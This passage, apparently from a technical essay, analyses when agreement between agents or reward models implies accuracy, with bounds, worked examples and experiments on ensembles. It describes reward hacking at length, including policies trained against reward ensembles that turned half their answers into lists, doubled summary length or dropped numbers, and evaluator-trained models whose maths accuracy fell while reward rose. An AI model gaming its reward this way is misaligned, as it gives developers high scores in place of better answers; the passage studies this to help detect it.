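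Individual runs also varied widely around these averages. When agents sent beliefs at every step, the standard deviation of the probability on the true cell was 0.47, almost the highest possible for an average of 0.66. The agents were therefore nearly certain of the right cell in about two thirds of the runs and gave it almost no probability in the rest. Every failed run with best guesses or ungated beliefs ended in close agreement. With gated beliefs, 29% of runs failed, but only 1.6% of all runs both failed and ended in close agreement.

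The agents meet more of the theorems' conditions than people do. They want to find the same target, start with nearly identical beliefs, report honestly and have private observations. They also have perfect sensors, so no observation ever directly suggests that the target is in a wrong cell. But they do not update by Bayes' rule. In the two belief protocols, an agent with belief b(c) in cell c computes

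b′(c) ∝ b(c) + Σ w_j m_j(c),

where m_j(c) is the probability in agent j's message. The weight w_j is proportional to 1 divided by j's entropy, up to a cap of 0.8, so confident agents count for more.

This rule treats a repeated message as new evidence. Suppose all four agents assign almost equal probability to every cell but happen to rank the same five slightly above the others. The weights add up to 1, so each round of messages doubles the probability of those five cells relative to the rest. After nine rounds, they hold about half of the total probability, although no agent has observed anything there.

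Gating prevents most of this repetition. An agent that finds the target becomes much more certain, so it sends a message, and that message gets a large weight. Successful runs took longer with gating, averaging 93 steps instead of 83. Gating also helps on larger grids. With 10,000 cells and three agents required, ungated teams agreed but failed in 55% of runs, compared with 3.5% for gated teams.

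Farr and colleagues call failure with close agreement "malignant epistemic herding", but their measure does not show whether the agents were confident in a wrong cell. Agents that all considered every cell equally likely would also count. The update rule makes false confidence the more likely explanation when messages are frequent, but measuring the agents' certainty in failed runs directly would show which explanation is correct.

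## What agreement shows about a reward model, and what it does not

If two reward models agree closely on every response, it makes little difference which one a developer uses. Suppose both score responses from 0 to 1, and their scores r and r′ for the same response never differ by more than ε. The models then rank two responses in the same order whenever either model scores them more than 2ε apart. The response that r′ ranks highest also scores within 2ε of the best response under r.

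To prove the claim about ranking, suppose r(y₁) exceeds r(y₂) by more than 2ε. Then

r′(y₁) ≥ r(y₁) − ε > r(y₂) + ε ≥ r′(y₂).

For the claim about the best response, let a be the best response under r and b the best under r′. Since r′(b) is at least r′(a),

r(b) ≥ r′(b) − ε ≥ r′(a) − ε ≥ r(a) − 2ε.

Neither limit can be lower. With ε = 0.1, one model could score two responses 0.7 and 0.5, and a second could score both 0.6. A developer who relied on the second model might pick the response that the first scores 0.5, and would lose 0.2 under the first model. Averaging the two models halves the possible loss, because the average is within ε/2 of each. The same argument applies to policies, because a policy's average reward under the two models differs by at most ε.

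These guarantees are weak at the tolerance of 0.2 from the painkiller case. Two models could meet it and still rank two responses in opposite orders, even when one model's scores for them differ by 0.39.

### Optimisation against the exceptions

(ε, δ)-agreement guarantees less than this, because it allows gaps of any size in a share δ of cases. Developers use reward models to select responses, and selection can favour these exceptions. The exceptions would matter little if developers only scored typical responses.

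The simplest method is *best-of-n* sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. If 1% of the possible responses to each prompt are exceptions, 100 independent samples will include at least one with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Samples | At least one exception, δ = 0.01 | At least one exception, δ = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
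| 1 | 1% | 0.05% |
| 16 | 15% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 39% |

An exception does harm only if it affects the choice, for instance because the reward model overrates a bad response. If no sample is an exception, the developer loses at most 2ε compared with the best of the samples. Otherwise the loss could be as large as 1. The expected loss is therefore at most

2ε + 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ.

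With ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and 100 samples, this is 0.73, which guarantees very little. Lowering δ to 0.0005 reduces it to 0.15 but makes Aaronson's limit on the number of messages 20 times as high.

The calculation assumes that exceptions are spread evenly over prompts. If they all involve the one user in 100 who is in crisis, drawing more responses does not increase the number of users affected, but every response to a user in crisis could be an exception.

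Reinforcement learning can favour exceptions much more strongly. Under the usual training objective, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward and β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Suppose a reward model wrongly gives a reward of 1 to the exceptional 1% of responses and 0.5 to all others. The best policy then produces exceptions 60% of the time with β = 0.1 and 99.6% of the time with β = 0.05.

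Optimisation can also reduce agreement between reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a language model to summarise Reddit posts and repeatedly checked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked its summaries. The rankings became less similar during training, especially when the penalty was weak. A developer who measures δ on the original model's responses therefore doesn't know its value for the trained model's responses.

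### Whether reward hacking is inevitable

*Reward hacking* means getting high scores by exploiting a reward model's errors instead of giving better responses. Nayebi calls it "globally inevitable" in large state spaces, based on his sampling bound. Raters who draw only a limited number of samples will probably miss a difference that concerns only rare states.

Several more things have to happen before a policy exploits a state that nobody sampled:

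1. The reward model has to be wrong about the state. Almost every response a reward model scores is new to it, but it can often judge new responses correctly from similar ones.
2. The error has to make the response score higher than the good alternatives. If the reward model underrates a response, the developer may lose a good answer, but the policy gains nothing by producing it.
3. The policy has to be able to bring the state about. A state includes the prompt and its context, which the user usually chooses.
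4. Training has to find the response and reinforce it enough to overcome the penalty for leaving the reference model, before the developer notices and corrects the reward model.

Nayebi's bound doesn't cover any of these steps, because his model has no policy that trains against the agreed reward. The bound also shows only that some pair of raters needs many samples, which is too weak to show that any outcome is inevitable. He adds that reward hacking arises even for raters with unlimited computation, citing his lower bound for messages that shift beliefs gradually. That bound is on the number of bits such raters need to establish a common prior, and it doesn't involve a policy either.

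Rarity also makes a state harder for an optimiser to find. If a response has a probability of one in a million, best-of-100 sampling will draw it about once in 10,000 attempts. In Nayebi's extreme case, where the probability shrinks exponentially with the number of states, sampling would practically never find it.

Reinforcement learning has an advantage over sampling when small changes to a response gradually raise its reward. If each added bullet point raises the reward a little, training can reach responses that the original model would almost never write. But this requires an error that follows a pattern across many responses, and raters could find such an error in ordinary samples if they looked for it.

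The bound does support the weaker claim that raters with a limited number of samples cannot rule out an exploitable state. With strong enough optimisation, some reward hacking is then likely in practice. Nayebi's advice to concentrate testing on the most dangerous parts of the state space is sensible, even though the bound does not show that reward hacking is inevitable.

### Agreement on an uninformed answer

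Raters can agree perfectly on an estimate that leaves out most of what they know. In the earlier example, two raters each hold one random bit. Suppose a response is good if the bits differ. Before exchanging any messages, both raters put the probability that it is good at 1/2, so they already meet the criterion of agreement with both tolerances at zero.

Their average squared error is 1/4, the same as for someone with no information, even though their combined information determines the answer. Aaronson's theorem applies to these raters, but it only limits how long they take to agree.

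Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, look for conditions that exclude such cases. They call a rater accurate if its estimate is close to the one it would make after seeing the other rater's private data. That estimate is the best the two raters can make together, but it can still be far from the truth if their data are poor.

### When agreement implies accuracy

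Frongillo and colleagues' condition is that the raters' data are *substitutes*, meaning that each rater's data are worth less to someone who already has the other's. Here, the worth of data is how much they reduce the average squared error. In the two-bit example, A's bit is worth nothing alone and 1/4 to someone who knows B's bit, so the bits are the opposite of substitutes.

The condition must keep holding as the raters talk. Let S be any set of A's possible data and T any set of B's, and suppose it is known that A's data are in S and B's are in T. Learning A's data must then reduce the error of someone who also knows B's data by no more than it reduces the error of someone who doesn't. Frongillo and colleagues call this *rectangle substitutes*, because S and T mark out a rectangle in a table with A's possible data as rows and B's as columns.

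They prove that if the average squared gap between the raters' estimates is at most 4ε, each rater's average squared error, compared with pooling the data, is at most 10ε^(1/3). This bound holds for any protocol the raters use to reach agreement.

The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into short intervals. If the raters nearly agree, their estimates usually fall in the same interval, so B would learn little from being told which interval A's estimate is in. Once B knows the interval, A's remaining data can only move A's estimate within it. The substitutes condition implies that these data are worth no more to B than to someone without B's data, so B must already be close to the pooled estimate. Shorter intervals make the remaining data less valuable but make the two estimates more likely to fall in different intervals. Balancing these two effects gives the cube root.

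The guarantee is informative only when the raters agree extremely closely. A rater that averages over what it doesn't know already has an average squared error of at most 1/4, and the bound falls below 1/4 only when the typical gap between the raters is under 0.008. Guaranteeing an average squared error of 0.01 requires a typical gap of about 0.00006. These figures use the constants in the theorem, and actual errors may be much smaller.

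If the condition fails by a small amount, the guarantee weakens by the same amount. In the painkiller case, with all four states equally likely, knowing the dose reduces the average squared error by 0.09 for someone who knows nothing else and by 0.10 for someone who already knows whether the patient is a child. The condition therefore fails by 0.01, and the error bound rises by 0.01. In the two-bit example it fails by 1/4, so the bound is uninformative.

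A developer who can't see the private data can't directly check the condition. It is more plausible when both raters have evidence about the same feature of a response, such as two opinions on whether a dose is correct, than when one rater's fact reverses the meaning of the other's.

Agreement also lasts under rectangle substitutes. Raters who agree closely are already near the pooled estimate, and further messages cannot move them far from it. Without this condition, Aaronson's raters can agree at one step and disagree at a later one.

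The choice of error measure matters for rare harms. Frongillo and colleagues give the example of one person who puts the probability of a catastrophe at 10⁻¹⁰ and another who puts it at 10⁻². The gap is about 0.01, well within most tolerances. Over a million conversations, however, the first probability implies practically no catastrophes and the second implies 10,000. Frongillo and colleagues extend their theorem to other error measures, including the Kullback-Leibler divergence, under which such a difference is large.

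*False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) uses a condition that is easier to recognise, which is that the raters' private data must be independent once the outcome is known. Suppose a response is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and raters A and B each run a check that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. If both checks indicate that the response is safe, A announces a 0.8 probability that it is safe, and B then announces 0.94, which uses everything the two of them know. The two-bit example fails this condition because anyone who knows whether the response is good can work out one bit from the other.

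Kong and Schoenebeck show that if each of n raters' private data could add at most ε bits of information about the outcome to what the messages have already revealed, all the data together could add at most nε bits. For four raters and ε = 0.01, that limit is 0.04 bits. The proof relies on their condition, under which several raters' data together never add more information than the sum of what each adds separately.

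Two hospitals whose clinicians judge a reply separately might come close to meeting this condition. Two reward models fitted to the same comparisons probably do not, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Identical datasets do count as substitutes under Frongillo and colleagues' definition, because a second copy adds nothing to the first. But if both models learned from raters who favoured long answers, pooling their data would preserve the bias, so the models could be accurate in Frongillo and colleagues' sense and still overrate every long answer.

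Observed outcomes can provide some protection against this. In the calibrated protocol of Collina and colleagues, the final predictions are at least about as accurate as either rater's first predictions. But matching a predictor trained on the pooled data requires the additional conditions of collaborative prediction.

### How much value agreement can lose

Raters who only have to choose an action can also agree too early. In August 2026, Bedaywi and colleagues calculated how much value can be lost this way. In their model, two raters tell a third party which action they expect to be best, and everyone receives the same reward.

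One of their examples works like the two-bit case with larger numbers. Each of two raters holds a random number from 0 to 1,023. The right response is the one whose number equals the sum of the raters' numbers, wrapping around to 0 after 1,023. A correct choice earns slightly more when the answer is 0. A rater can't infer anything about the sum from its own number, so both recommend response 0 for the small bonus, and their later announcements don't change this. They are right once in 1,024 cases. If each had sent its number, using 20 bits in total, the third party would always have been right.

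Bedaywi and colleagues also prove that agreement can't do much worse than this. They call agreement *lasting* if further announcements would never change the recommended action. If rewards are never negative and some k-bit protocol achieves an expected reward of α, two raters in lasting agreement achieve at least α × 2^(−k/2). This guarantees half the attainable reward when two bits are enough, but only about a thousandth when 20 bits are necessary, as in the example.

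With N raters, the exponent becomes −k(N − 1)/N, so the guarantee weakens as more raters divide the information. If four bits are enough, two raters keep at least a quarter of the attainable reward, but ten raters are guaranteed only about 8%.

The raters may also take a long time to reach lasting agreement. In another example, each rater holds a number from 1 to 1,000, the two numbers differ by at most one, and the raters must say whether the numbers are equal. The probabilities are set so that a rater expects the numbers to differ unless its own is at either end of the remaining range, where it has only one neighbour instead of two. If both hold 500, both announce "different". This rules out 1 and 1,000, since a rater holding either would have said "equal". Each later round removes only the two numbers at the ends. The raters agree on the wrong answer for 499 rounds before they both switch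 to "equal".

They could have resolved this with two bits if each had reported whether its number was odd or even. The best messages therefore depend on how the raters' data combine, and estimates or recommendations can be a poor choice. These examples are constructed to be difficult, and Bedaywi and colleagues do not estimate how often preference data resemble them.

### Reward models that share their errors

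Developers often treat agreement among reward models as evidence that a score is correct. They train several models, called an *ensemble*, and use the average of their scores or a more cautious combination. One cautious method subtracts a multiple of the spread between the scores from the average, which penalises responses on which the models disagree.

Averaging the scores of several reward models reduces their individual errors but not the error they share. Suppose each model's score is the true quality plus a shared error and an error of its own, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the errors are normally distributed and independent between responses, and a developer picks the highest-scoring of 100 equally good responses, the score will overrate that response by about 0.35 on average with one model and 0.27 with five. Adding more models brings this closer to 0.25 but never below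 it.

The spread between the models reflects only the errors specific to each model. If those errors had a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the models would typically agree to within about 0.01, but they would still overrate the chosen response by 0.25. A small spread can therefore mean either that the models are all accurate or that they are all wrong in the same way.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues argued from early experiments with synthetic preference labels that ensembles are effective against reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and reached a less favourable conclusion.

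Researchers pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each one five times per task, which produced 25 reward models for every task and size. On data similar to their training data, the models were almost equally accurate. For the largest models on the Reddit task, average accuracy was 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, their choices differed more than half the time. Some of these choices were probably between responses of nearly equal quality, so the figure doesn't measure how much the disagreements affected the quality of the chosen responses.

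Ensembles of five improved the choice of responses. The table gives results for the largest models on the Reddit task, with each ensemble's scores averaged. A win means that an even larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than one from the original policy.

| Reward used to choose summaries | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five models with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
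| Five models with different pretraining | 90.0% |

The larger model was trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the errors it was supposed to detect. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used a judge that was not trained on those data, a separate language model. Its judgments confirmed that ensembles were better than single models, but also revealed more reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

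Some kinds of hacking persisted even when the five models had different pretraining. In the human data for the helpfulness task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which left fewer chances for error.

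All five models in each ensemble rewarded these changes, so a penalty for disagreement could not have prevented them. The hacks also exaggerated ordinary features of responses, such as lists, which were already common enough for any rater to notice, unlike the rare states in Nayebi's argument. This experiment therefore supports his expectation that reward hacking will occur, but the hacking arose through a different mechanism.

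Later designs have mostly tried to make ensembles use less compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes some researchers who let the models share one network and give each its own final layer, and others who train a small set of extra weights for each model. A comparison found the second approach more effective against reward hacking. Other researchers average the parameters of several models into one. When the models all start from the same pretrained network, though, they may inherit the same errors.

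Using several models as judges has not removed the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on maths problems without giving it the correct answers, using other models' evaluations of its solutions as the reward. The reward was smoother with several evaluators than with one. But after an initial improvement, accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems fell while the evaluators' combined reward kept rising. The trained model had apparently learned to write solutions that all the evaluators rated highly.

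The maths problems have known answers, so the researchers could see accuracy fall. Preference data usually don't allow this check, but a developer can compare the trained policy's responses with those in the original data, as Eisenstein and colleagues did for lists, length and numbers. This comparison can reveal a jump in list use from 8% to 50% without a reward model, but only if someone thinks to count lists.
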